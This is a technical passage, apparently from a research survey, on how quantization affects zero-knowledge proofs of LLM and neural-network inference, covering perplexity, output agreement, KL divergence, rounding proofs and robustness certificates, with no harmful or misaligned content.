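| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.17 | 13.44 | 13.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.30 | 9.13 | 9.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.10 | 10.81 | 10.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.61 | 14.37 | 14.39 |

At 12 bits, giving each token its own scale recovered essentially all of the loss from moving down from 16 bits. The loss therefore came from where the available integers were placed rather than how many there were. Coarse steps probably did more damage than clipping, because Llama-3.1-8B also did badly on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 10.30 instead of 5.97. Its scales came from similar text, so values should rarely have exceeded the range they set.

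Other changes to the scales helped less. Restricting them to powers of two or expressing the rescaling factors as ratios of integers made little difference for most models. Asymmetric quantization, which lets the range extend further on one side of zero, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 15.17 to 14.27 but slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's.

This comparison stopped at 12 bits, so it doesn't show that a scale for each token would be enough at 8 bits. One of a token's activations can also be far larger than the rest, and it then sets the step for all of them. Several methods address this. LLM.int8() computes the outliers at higher precision. SmoothQuant divides the large activations by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by it. QuaRot rotates the whole activation vector.

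Rotation works because it doesn't change the exact result. If R is an orthogonal matrix, so that R times its transpose Rᵀ is the identity, then

(xR)(RᵀW) = xW.

The provider can fold Rᵀ into the weights in advance, and the network then quantizes xR instead of x. If one entry of x has size M and the other n − 1 are close to zero, a suitable rotation spreads M into n entries of about M/√n each. For n = 5,120, this makes the largest entry, and therefore the quantization step, about 70 times smaller. The rotation adds little work to proving because most of it is folded into weights that the prover would have multiplied by anyway.

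Sable combines these methods inside a provable network. Solberg rotates the activations and gives each row of activations and each column of weights its own power-of-two scale. The matrix products take 8-bit integers, while the activations between them keep 24 bits. On WikiText-2, perplexity was 8.3% higher than the BF16 model's. So 8-bit operands can work in a provable network, although the loss is still noticeable.

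Solberg traced about a third of this loss to rounding the queries and keys to 8 bits. Attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so the scale of the score is the product of their scales. Making the query's scale finer and the key's coarser by the same factor leaves the score's scale unchanged but shifts rounding error from the query to the key. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg chose the best balance between the two scales for each group of attention heads. This adds no work to the proof, and it removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B.

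With these settings, both Qwen3 models came within 1.6 points of BF16 on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are among the few task scores for large language models whose full integer function has a working prover. The scores come from running the integer function without proving each answer, but Sable's definition fixes every rounding step, so a proof would be about the same outputs.

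### What other proof systems report

The proof system zkLLM has the smallest losses for language models of several billion parameters. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) measured perplexity on C4 for eight models, with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity rose from 26.56 to 26.65 for OPT-125M, the smallest model, from 12.06 to 12.07 for OPT-13B, from 7.036 to 7.049 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 6.520 to 6.528 for LLaMA-2-13B. The largest relative increase was about 0.3%.

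These results don't necessarily conflict with the failures that Yoon and colleagues found at 16 bits, because the two systems use 16 bits differently. In zkLLM, one unit always stands for 1/65,536, however large the values become. An activation of 1,000 is stored as 65,536,000, which takes 26 bits and fits easily in the proof's field of about 254 bits. Yoon and colleagues instead limit each stored number to 16 bits, including its sign, so an array with a maximum of 1,000 has a step of 1,000/32,767, or about 0.03, which is 2,000 times coarser than zkLLM's.

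Sun and colleagues also avoid a single large table for the exponential. They split its input into 16-bit pieces and use the identity

e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b

to look up each piece separately and multiply the results. Two tables of 65,536 entries can then do the work of one with 4.3 billion. The method relies on the exponential turning sums into products, so it doesn't carry over to the reciprocal square root, where Yoon and colleagues found the failures.

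The higher precision probably adds to zkLLM's proving time. Solberg calculates that zkLLM needs 40 to 64 times as much proving time per parameter and token as Sable, which uses a 31-bit field but also runs on a newer GPU. A zkLLM proof of one 2,048-token sequence through LLaMA-2-13B takes 803 seconds. Because proving is so slow, the perplexities almost certainly come from running the quantized computation without proofs, as in the image benchmarks.

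The evidence for zkGPT comes from one small model, GPT-2, whose perplexity Qu and colleagues measured on three text collections. It rose by 1% or less on each, from 29.3 to 29.5 on WikiText-2, from 41.3 to 41.7 on the Penn Treebank and from 48.4 to 48.7 on LAMBADA. GPT-2 also tolerates 12-bit tables that ruin every newer model in Yoon and colleagues' comparison, so these results are weak evidence of how the same quantization would affect a current model.

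NanoZK's results are harder to reconcile with the rest. Wang reports that its lookup tables leave perplexity exactly unchanged, and tested accuracy with 16-bit tables on GPT-2 variants and TinyLlama-1.1B, using 128-token sequences. In Yoon and colleagues' simulation, 16-bit tables tripled TinyLlama's perplexity. Different table ranges could explain this, since a narrower range gives a finer step, and Wang's shorter sequences may also have contained fewer extreme values. Perplexity can only have been unchanged to the number of digits reported, because rounding the inputs of a nonlinear function changes the probabilities at least slightly. The TinyLlama tests also did not involve complete proofs. The largest block that Wang proved from end to end was 128 activations wide, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small.

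Reports on other systems give similarity instead of accuracy. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 "without any significant loss in accuracy". The project's page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, reports a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the floating-point baseline for GPT-2 at 12 bits. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes "very high cosine similarity" for Gemma-3 under its zkPyTorch compiler. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports "improved numerical fidelity", which refers to the accuracy of the approximations, not the model's test scores.

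Accuracy loss cannbe worked out from cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A value of 99.6% corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees, which allows an error about 9% as large as the output itself. The measure also ignores the vectors' length, so doubling all of a language model's output scores would leave the similarity at 100% but make its predictions far more confident, which changes perplexity. And if two tokens have scores of 10.0 and 10.1 in one network and 10.1 and 10.0 in the other, the similarity is 99.995%, yet the networks rank different tokens first.

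A result for GPT-2 can fail to hold for another model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, a later project built on DeepProve's code, Lim and Yong (2026) quantized TinyLlama-1.1B. DeepProve's general-purpose method for choosing scales cut the residual stream to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. When they switched to a method designed for language models, which keeps about 24 bits in the residual stream, the predictions again resembled those of the floating-point model. Both methods used the same nominal bit-width for the inputs to the matrix products.

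The residual stream is vulnerable to rounding because every block reads from it and adds to it. With 12 bits, it has 2,047 steps on either side of zero. If its largest value is 2,000, one step is about 1, so any contribution smaller than about 0.5 disappears when the network rounds the sum, and this can happen at every block. Yoon and colleagues, Solberg, and Lim and Yong all keep the residual stream at about 24 bits, even where their matrix products take 8-bit or 12-bit inputs. A label such as W8A16 or "12-bit" therefore doesn't specify the precision of the residual stream, on which the model's accuracy may depend most.

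## Agreement of outputs, and why equal accuracy does not show it

Two networks with the same accuracy can answer many inputs differently, because each can be right where the other is wrong. Accuracy compares a network's answers with the correct labels, so someone who has a proof about the quantized network and wants to know whether the floating-point model would have given the same answer has to compare the two networks' outputs.

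### The range of disagreement behind two accuracies

Write F(x) for the floating-point model's decision on an input x and Q(x) for the quantized network's. Over n inputs,

agreement = (number of inputs with F(x) = Q(x)) / n.

This calculation needs no labels. If there are labels, every input also falls into one of four groups, whose shares add up to 100%:

| | Quantized network right | Quantized network wrong |
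|---|---|---|
| Floating-point model right | a | b |
| Floating-point model wrong | c | d |

Let a be the share of inputs that both networks get right, b the share that only the floating-point model gets right, and c the share that only the quantized network gets right. The floating-point model's accuracy is a + b and the quantized network's is a + c, so the accuracy loss is b − c. Exactly one network is right on a share b + c of the inputs, and the two outputs differ on all of these, even when b equals c and the accuracy loss is zero.

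ResNet-20, for example, scored 68.7% in floating point and 67.9% after quantization, so b − c is 0.8%. If the quantized network is never right where the floating-point model is wrong, then c is zero and b + c is also 0.8%. At the other extreme, the quantized network is right on every image that the floating-point model gets wrong, so c is 31.3%, b is 32.1%, and exactly one network is right on 63.4% of the images. Agreement could be anywhere from 36.6% to 99.2%. The lower end is implausible for two networks with nearly the same weights, but the two accuracies don't rule it out.

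High agreement does imply similar accuracy. If two networks agree on 99% of a test set, their accuracies on it differ by at most one percentage point, because each disagreement changes the number of right answers by at most one.

Perplexity has the same weakness as accuracy, since it depends only on the average log-probability of the actual tokens. Suppose the floating-point model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and the quantized model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.16 for each model, so both have a perplexity of 2.5, although their predictions differ. Cosine similarity compares the models' outputs directly, but it can be nearly 100% even when their top choices differ.

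### Answer flips and correctness agreement

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted *flips* in compressed language models. Flips are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is b + c in the table above. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points on seven benchmarks, but flipped up to 13.6% of the answers. The exception was a method with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which caused hardly any flips.

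Gains nearly match losses, even though a random change to a four-option answer always spoils a right answer and corrects a wrong one only about a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers change more often, because the model's two best options tend to be closer together on those questions. When they quantized Llama-2-70B to 4 bits with one method, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

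Suppose such a model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization then changes about 32 right answers and 46 wrong ones. If a third of the 46 become correct, the model gains 15 right answers and loses 32, so its accuracy falls by 1.7 points. But 47 answers have switched between right and wrong, and another 31 have changed from one wrong option to another.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (*The Illusion of Equivalency*, 2026) measure *correctness agreement*, the share of questions that both networks get right. This share is *a* in the table, so the share that exactly one network gets right is the sum of the two accuracies minus 2*a*. They quantized the weights of four language models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to between 2 and 8 bits and tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

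Their most striking case is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, where each question has two options. The original model and a 6-bit version both scored 52%, but correctness agreement (both models right) was only 29.4%. Exactly one of them was right on 52 + 52 − 2 × 29.4 = 45.2% of the questions, so they gave the same answer on the other 54.8%, compared with 50% expected from two coin tosses.

These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of quantization. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 62.8% on the science questions of ARC when its weights went from full precision to 8 bits, but lost less than one further point from 8 bits to 4. Vicuna-7B gained more than ten points at 8 bits. Since 8-bit weights rarely have such large effects, the original models may have run with different software or prompts from the quantized ones. Rababah and colleagues also give a flip rate of 31.8% for Mistral-7B on ARC, but this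 includes the questions that both versions got wrong. They report that the two versions scored 80.8% and 71.0% and were both right on 68.2% of the questions, so exactly one version was right on 15.4%.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They tested two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the BF16 original, but about 1,000 decisions (3.2%) changed, of which 436 became worse and 430 better.

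They also measured how many decisions change without quantization, on a subset of 2,400 questions. Restarting a BF16 server with the same settings changed 0 to 4 decisions, and moving the BF16 model to different serving software changed 6 to 16. Quantization to 8 bits changed 21 to 51, and to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. Only about 99.3% to 99.8% of the floating-point model's decisions therefore stay the same when the serving software changes, and it would be unreasonable to expect closer agreement from a quantized network.

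None of these three studies tested a provable network, which also has to round its nonlinear functions, so their percentages don't carry over directly.

### Comparing probabilities instead of choices

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and two networks can differ in these probabilities even when they choose the same token. Let p(v) be the floating-point model's probability for token v, and q(v) the quantized network's. The *KL divergence* at one position in a text is

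KL = Σᵥ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

and reports usually give its average over many positions. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A small KL divergence between two networks' outputs doesn't guarantee that they choose the same token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 in one network and 0.49 and 0.51 in the other, the KL divergence is 0.0008, but the networks choose different tokens. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in one network and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other, the divergence is 0.12, about 150 times as large, but both networks choose the same token.

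Yoon and colleagues combine KL with two measures of overlap. *Top-5 overlap* is the share of the five most probable tokens that the two networks have in common, regardless of order. *Bottom-20% overlap* is the share of positions the two networks have in common when each network's positions are limited to the 20% where it gave the actual token the lowest probability. Two unrelated selections of positions would overlap by about 0.2.

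They scored 8,192 tokens of WikiText-2, using 24-bit normalization tables where a model needs them:

| Model | KL, W16A16 | KL, W12A12 | Top-5, W16A16 | Top-5, W12A12 | Bottom-20%, W16A16 | Bottom-20%, W12A12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.215 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.552 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
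| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

At 16 bits, the quantized Llama-3.1-8B shares an average of 4.8 of its top five tokens with the BF16 model, but only 3.3 at 12 bits. Qwen2.5-7B has about three to four times the KL divergence of the other models at 16 bits, even though its perplexity is close to its BF16 model's. The lookup tables add little to the KL divergence at 16 bits, since Llama's was already 0.0038 with exact nonlinear functions. Some of the remaining divergence may come from rounding error in the BF16 simulation.

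The table doesn't include agreement on the most probable token, but we can estimate it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average *total variation* across positions, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. Total variation at a position is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(v) and q(v).

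KL is harder to convert into a share of changed tokens. That share was roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the factor varied from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.004 could therefore mean that 0.8% to 3.6% of top tokens change. For ordinary WikiText passages the typical factor was 0.46. At that factor, about 3% of top tokens would change for Llama-3.1-8B at W16A16, and at least a third at W12A12. These are rough estimates, because Felicio didn't test provable networks.

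### A proof that depends on the least likely tokens

Some proofs are about a statistic calculated from the model's probabilities, rather than about the model's answer. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a provider that has to disclose whether a text was in its training data but wants to keep the model secret. They use a test called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of the K% least probable tokens in the text. If the average is above a threshold, the text was probably in the training data, because a text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words with very low probabilities.

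The proof looks up each log-probability in a table and shows that a sorted list contains the same values. It then adds the lowest ones and compares the sum with the threshold. Only the verdict becomes public. This part takes about 3 seconds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, but the provider must also prove the language model's computation.

The verdict depends on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, so the relevant measure is bottom-20% overlap rather than agreement on the most probable token. With 16 bits, about 98% of the selected positions match for most models. With 12 bits, almost a quarter of the selected positions differ for Llama-3.1-8B.

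Even complete overlap wouldn't guarantee the same verdict. Suppose the two least likely tokens have log-probabilities of −6.0 and −5.0 in the floating-point model and −5.9 and −4.9 in the quantized network. The averages are −5.5 and −5.4, so with a threshold of −5.45, only the quantized network's score indicates that the text was in the training data, even though the selected tokens are the same. Yoon and colleagues measured the overlap but not how often the verdicts agree. They also selected the least likely positions from all 8,192 tokens together, whereas the real test selects them within a single text.

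The number format in this proof introduces a further error because it stores each probability as a multiple of 1/65,536, with that fraction as the minimum. A token with a probability of one in a million therefore counts as about 15 times more likely than it is, with a log-probability of −11.1 instead of −13.8. The relative rounding error is largest for the lowest probabilities, and the verdict depends on these. Calibrating the threshold with the same number format could offset part of this error.

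### One changed token changes the rest of the reply

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The two networks have the same input until they choose different tokens. After that, even identical networks could continue differently because their inputs differ.

If the networks agree on each token with probability a, independently of the other tokens, the chance that their n-token replies are identical is aⁿ. With 99% agreement and 500 tokens, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and the first difference comes at the 100th token on average. For 99% of 500-token replies to be identical, the networks would have to agree on 99.998% of tokens.

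Real disagreements cluster in certain replies. They occur mostly where the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, and some replies contain many such places while others contain hardly any. Chen (2026) found this link to near-ties in *The Integer Alibi* when comparing two implementations of the same 8-bit arithmetic. Suppose the networks agree on every token in half of all replies and on 98% of tokens in the other half. Average agreement is still 99%, but half of the replies are identical, instead of the 0.7% expected if disagreements were independent.

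Uneven risk within a reply has the opposite effect. If every 500-token reply has ten positions with a 50% chance of changing and 490 that can't change, average agreement is again 99%, but only one reply in 1,024 stays the same. The average alone therefore doesn't determine how many replies are identical. In a related setting, where one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them, Felicio found that assuming independence overestimated acceptance for all 43 pairs of models, because disagreements cluster.

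### Fixed text and free generation

In free generation, each network continues from its own tokens, so one difference can lead to others later. Researchers can separate the effect of quantization at each position from this cascade by having both networks score a fixed text, so that both receive the same preceding tokens.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write replies to 15 prompts and scored those replies with a version quantized to 5.7 bits per weight. The two models agreed on 98.1% of the 6,531 tokens. Every reply still contained at least one disagreement, so the quantized model would have written a different reply to each prompt if it had generated its own. Helcig and colleagues judged all 124 differences to be stylistic, but scoring a fixed text can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how a reply would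 have continued after the changed token.

Agreement also depends on the text used to measure it. Sable's 86.3% agreement on encyclopedia text isn't directly comparable with 98.1% on a model's own replies. Those replies contain only the original model's top choices, which often have high probabilities, while encyclopedia text has many places where several continuations are about equally likely.

In free generation, even switching from one floating-point format to another often changes the text a model produces. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, always taking the most probable token. Between 49% and 100% of the replies differed, depending on the model and benchmark. Changing the hardware can also change the text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU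 Architectures* (2026) reports that BF16 replies from different types of GPU first diverge after 65 to 208 tokens on average.

Outputs with different text can still give the same result. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short programs, only 26.2% of the programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. The model was less stable on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where 19% of its final answers changed between right and wrong.

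Many services also choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two runs of the same network then differ unless they use the same random numbers, so comparing the texts of two separate runs is a poor way to measure the effect of quantization. Helcig and colleagues instead calculate the *expected acceptance rate*, which is one minus the total variation. This is the highest probability with which the two networks can draw the same token when their random choices are coordinated.

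### Choosing a measure for a claim

| Claim about the quantized network | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| It is about as capable as the floating-point model | Accuracy loss on the task in question |
| It makes the same decisions | Agreement on the kind of inputs it will receive |
| Its token probabilities are close | Total variation or KL divergence on a fixed text |
| It gives the same verdict on a score such as Min-K% | Agreement of the verdicts |
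| It writes the same reply word for word | Share of identical replies in free generation |
| Its replies lead to the same results | Agreement of final answers or test outcomes in free generation |

Measuring token agreement can't replace testing the finished answers. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of top tokens on GSM8K. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8. A changed token can make a calculation wrong or only alter its wording.

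Showing very high agreement also takes a large test. If two networks agree on all 2,400 inputs in a test, the 95% confidence interval that Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate still includes disagreement rates up to 0.15%, or about one decision in 650.

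## What a proof about the quantized network says about the floating-point model

A valid proof of inference establishes that a committed network of whole numbers maps the input x to the output y. People who care about the floating-point model want to conclude that this model also gives y for x, or that it has some property, such as a high test score. Neither conclusion follows from the proof alone. The usual argument adds four premises:

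- **Derivation.** The integer weights came from that floating-point model by the declared rounding rule.
- **Calibration.** The developer fixed the ranges, scales and lookup tables by the declared procedure and did not choose them to change the network's behaviour.
- **Closeness.** On the input x, the two networks' outputs differ by no more than some known amount.
- **Survival.** The claimed property still holds if the outputs change by that amount.

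Strictly, closeness and survival are enough. If someone has shown that the outputs are close on x, it doesn't matter where the integer weights came from. Derivation and calibration matter because they are the usual reason to expect closeness. A carefully rounded network tends to behave like its original, but an arbitrary committed network may be unrelated to it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that the guarantee ties an output to the committed private weights, not to "any external reference model or public weight hash".

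### Checking how the developer rounded the weights

A proof could cover derivation. The developer would commit to the original weights as well as the integers, and prove for each pair that the integer is the correct rounding. For a weight w, an integer q and a scale s, rounding to the nearest integer means that

|w − s · q| ≤ s/2.

Testing this doesn't take floating-point arithmetic, because every BF16 or FP32 number is a whole number times a power of two. Let u be a small common unit, so that w = m · u and s = k · u for whole numbers m and k. The prover supplies a remainder r and shows that

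2m + k = 2k · q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2k.

*Certified but Private* proves that each rescaling inside a computation is correct, using the same kind of identity and a range proof for the remainder.

For example, a weight of 0.737 and a scale of 0.02, measured in units of 0.001, give m = 737 and k = 20. Then 2m + k is 1,494, which equals 40 × 37 + 14. The integer 37 passes because the remainder, 14, is between 0 and 39. The integers 36 and 38 fail because they would leave remainders of 54 and −26.

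The proof also has to show that the scale follows the declared rule, for example that the largest weight is 127 steps from zero. Without this check, a scale of 6 would pass the test even though it rounds every weight up to 2.54 in magnitude to zero, because every error is still less than half the scale. In total, the proof takes about one equation and one range proof per weight, or about 32 billion of each for a model of the size Sable handles. The developer would do this once per model rather than for every reply.

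Some quantization methods complicate the test. If the developer rotates the weights before rounding them, the proof has to cover the rotation too. Other methods choose the integers jointly to reduce the error on sample data, so some weights aren't rounded to the nearest integer. Honestly quantized weights would then fail the half-scale test, and the proof would need a looser bound or would have to cover the whole optimization.

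Proof systems generally start after quantization. Yoon and colleagues define quantization as a procedure that turns the original model into a quantized one, but the relation they prove contains only the quantized model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which many parties train a model together, and each commits to its model only after quantizing it. *ZKPROV* (2025) is a closer precedent for proving the rounding itself. It proves for each layer that adding committed weight differences to a base model gives a derived one. Its purpose is to show which data a provider used for training, but a rounding proof could have the same structure, with the rounding errors as the differences.

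Even with a complete derivation proof, somebody still has to show that the committed original weights are those of the model whose scores the developer published. For a closed model, outsiders can't compute the commitment themselves, so an evaluator must have tested the committed weights.

### Ranges and lookup tables

Public lookup tables are easy to check, since anyone can recompute the 65,536 entries of a table for the exponential. The range that a table or a static scale covers is harder to check, because it depends on activations, which depend on hidden weights and the developer's sample inputs.

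Yoon and colleagues call a quantization scheme *statically compilable* if all its constants and tables are independent of the input. This stops a provider from adjusting them for each prompt, but not from choosing bad ones at the start. A proof could cover the choice if the provider committed to the sample texts and showed that each range matches the largest activation they cause. But developers usually measure these activations on the floating-point model, so an exact proof would have to include the floating-point arithmetic that quantization avoids. Calibrating on a high-precision integer version would avoid this problem. Sable's dynamic row scales don't have to be trusted, because the proof covers them.

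Honest calibration can also produce a bad network. A routine procedure produced the 16-bit normalization tables that multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by more than 1,000. A provider could prove that the network with those tables computed every output correctly, even though the outputs would be nonsense.

### Closeness on one input, and what survives it

Most evidence that the quantized network is close to the floating-point model is an average over inputs. Yoon and colleagues, for example, define the *fidelity error* of a quantization scheme as the expected distance between the two networks' outputs over some distribution of inputs. But an average KL divergence of 0.004 could mean that the networks match perfectly at 99 positions in 100 and have a divergence of 0.4 at the remaining one. The average doesn't show whether the networks match at a particular position x, and someone who chooses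 x deliberately may look for one where they don't. Showing that the networks are close on a particular input requires an error bound that holds for that input, which a proof could in principle include.

Song's FlashProve-Next proves the floating-point computation itself, within rounding tolerances, so it needs no comparison with a quantized model. It checks only a random sample of operations. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by compute, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

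Whether a property survives a given difference between the two networks depends on the property. For a decision, it depends on the *margin*, the gap between the highest and second-highest score. If each score may be off by up to d, the highest could fall by d while the second-highest rises by d, so the decision is safe when the margin is more than 2d. For example, scores of 7.2 and 6.5 have a margin of 0.7, so errors of up to 0.3 per score can't change the decision, but errors of 0.4 could. Given a bound d, adding this test to a proof only requires comparing the highest score with each of the others.

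### "This model produced this reply"

If "this model" means the quantized network, the proof establishes nearly all of the claim, but "produced" is slightly too strong. As Song notes about FlashProve-Next, such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which machine ran it. The provider might have obtained the same text some other way and run the network afterwards to make the proof.

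If "this model" means the floating-point model, the quantized network has to stay close to it at every token, and in long replies it often won't. If a provider serves text from a floating-point model and proves it later with a quantized one, even an honest provider can't produce a valid proof of the text it sent once the two networks choose different tokens. Song adds that these failures leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden activations.

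A weaker claim is that the provider did not switch to another network after publishing its commitment. This claim doesn't involve the floating-point model, but many customers mainly want protection against such a switch. A derivation proof would also show them that the committed network's weights are a correct rounding of the advertised model's weights, even though some of its replies differ from that model's.

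### "The model scores 90% on this test set"

A prover can run the quantized network on a whole test set and prove how many answers are right. In the federated-learning system, each client does this for its committed model. *zkLLMPoT* lets the auditor choose the text and the score to compute from the model's outputs after the trainer has committed to the weights.

If the quantized and floating-point models give the same answer on most test inputs, a proved accuracy for the first also bounds the accuracy of the second. At 99% agreement, a proved accuracy of 90% puts the floating-point model's accuracy between 89% and 91%. But measuring agreement requires running the floating-point model on the same test set, and anyone who can do that could count its correct answers directly. The bound is therefore useful only when the evidence for agreement comes from another source, such as similar inputs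 without labels or an error bound for each input.

Suppose such a bound is available for 10,000 test images. The quantized network classifies 9,000 correctly, 8,800 of them with a large enough margin to rule out a different decision by the floating-point model. It gets 1,000 wrong, and for 900 of these the margin also rules out a different decision. The floating-point model must get at least 8,800 right and at least 900 wrong, so its accuracy is between 88% and 91%. Small differences between the models have little effect on the test score, because one changed decision moves it by at most 0.01 percentage points and changes in opposite directions cancel.

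### "No small change to this input alters the decision"

A network is *locally robust* at an input if it makes the same decision for every input within a given distance. For images, the distance is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel. There are far too many such inputs to test one by one.

PANDA, a 2026 system that *Certified but Private* describes, produces proofs about local robustness for networks with hidden weights. It builds on CROWN, an algorithm that bounds a network's outputs over a whole neighbourhood of the input:

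1. CROWN works out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron's input can take.
2. Over that range, it encloses the neuron's nonlinear function between two straight lines. For ReLU between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3, and the lower line can be either zero or the input itself.
3. It combines these lines with the weights, working backwards to the network's input. The result is a linear upper bound on a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score.
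4. It finds the largest value of this bound in the neighbourhood. If the value is zero or less, that rival can't win.

PANDA's prover runs an integer version of CROWN, commits to all the intermediate values and proves that they satisfy the required equations and inequalities. For smooth functions such as tanh, it is enough to check each bounding line at four points: the two ends of the range and the two points where the function has the same slope as the line. The largest networks tested had 2.9 million parameters, and proofs for them took less than six minutes on average.

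According to the paper, the proof guarantees "satisfaction of the encoded quantized certification constraints", meaning that the prover followed the rules of integer CROWN. Proving that the quantized network is robust would also require showing that those rules are still valid after rounding, which the paper says it has not established. The paper also says that PANDA cannot provably guarantee the result of running CROWN over real numbers or in floating point.

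The gap exists because CROWN's reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. An upper bound is safe only if it is never too low, but PANDA rounds down whenever it rescales. With a unit of 0.001, an upper bound of 0.0004 would become 0 and pass the test, even though the exact bound doesn't rule out a win for the rival class. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down would prevent this. A concurrent system, Azkaban, uses interval analysis to give a provable guarantee despite quantization, but PANDA is faster and its proofs are much smaller.

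In place of a guarantee, *Certified but Private* reports *drift*, the percentage difference between PANDA's output bounds and CROWN's.

| Network | Nonlinear function | Bits | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | ReLU | 14 | 0.03% |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | ReLU | 14 | −0.01% |
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | Sigmoid | 14 | 1.66% |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | Sigmoid | 14 | 2.48% |
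| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | Tanh | 14 | 1.83% |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | Tanh | 14 | 6.33% |
| Telling robots from humans by their text | ReLU | 14 | −0.29% |
| Choosing safe actions for a lunar lander | ReLU | 14 | −0.09% |
| Adult, a fairness benchmark | ReLU | 8 | −12.60% |

The digit networks have 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. Drift is small for ReLU at 14 bits but larger for the smooth activation functions, where it grows with depth. The paper describes drift as limited to single-digit percentages. The 8-bit network's drift exceeds that, but it was measured in a single test of a network with ten neurons. Drift also goes in both directions, which suggests that PANDA's bounds are sometimes tighter than CROWN's and so not always conservative.

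The tests used only inputs that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them. Such tests could show whether PANDA wrongly refused a certificate, but not whether it made the more dangerous error of certifying an input that CROWN would refuse.

Even a robustness certificate for exact arithmetic can fail for the program that people run. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested small image classifiers with MIPVerify, a tool meant to decide local robustness exactly. They adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify barely certified it. Some input in the neighbourhood then has a margin close to zero, so a rounding error can change its classification. They searched around that input for an image that the running program would misclassify.

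Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the same convolution layers, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. These failures occurred on every implementation, with 32 on the one with the largest rounding errors. MIPVerify itself computes in floating point, so some failures may come from its own rounding errors rather than the classifier's.

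Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger neighbourhood than the one claimed, for example a radius of 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the extra distance makes up for the numerical error. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations around unaltered test images, so the problem isn't limited to images with adjusted brightness. It also notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantized ones, so a robustness certificate for either kind of network may not hold for the other.

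### "This is the model that passed the safety evaluation"

Safety evaluations often test for behaviour that is rare or that a developer might want to hide. A small average difference between the floating-point and quantized models is weak evidence that they match on such behaviour, and a dishonest developer can make it misleading. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a digit classifier that scored 98.11% in 64-bit floating point and 0.11% in 32-bit, with the same weights. None of the verification tools they tested detected the discrepancy.

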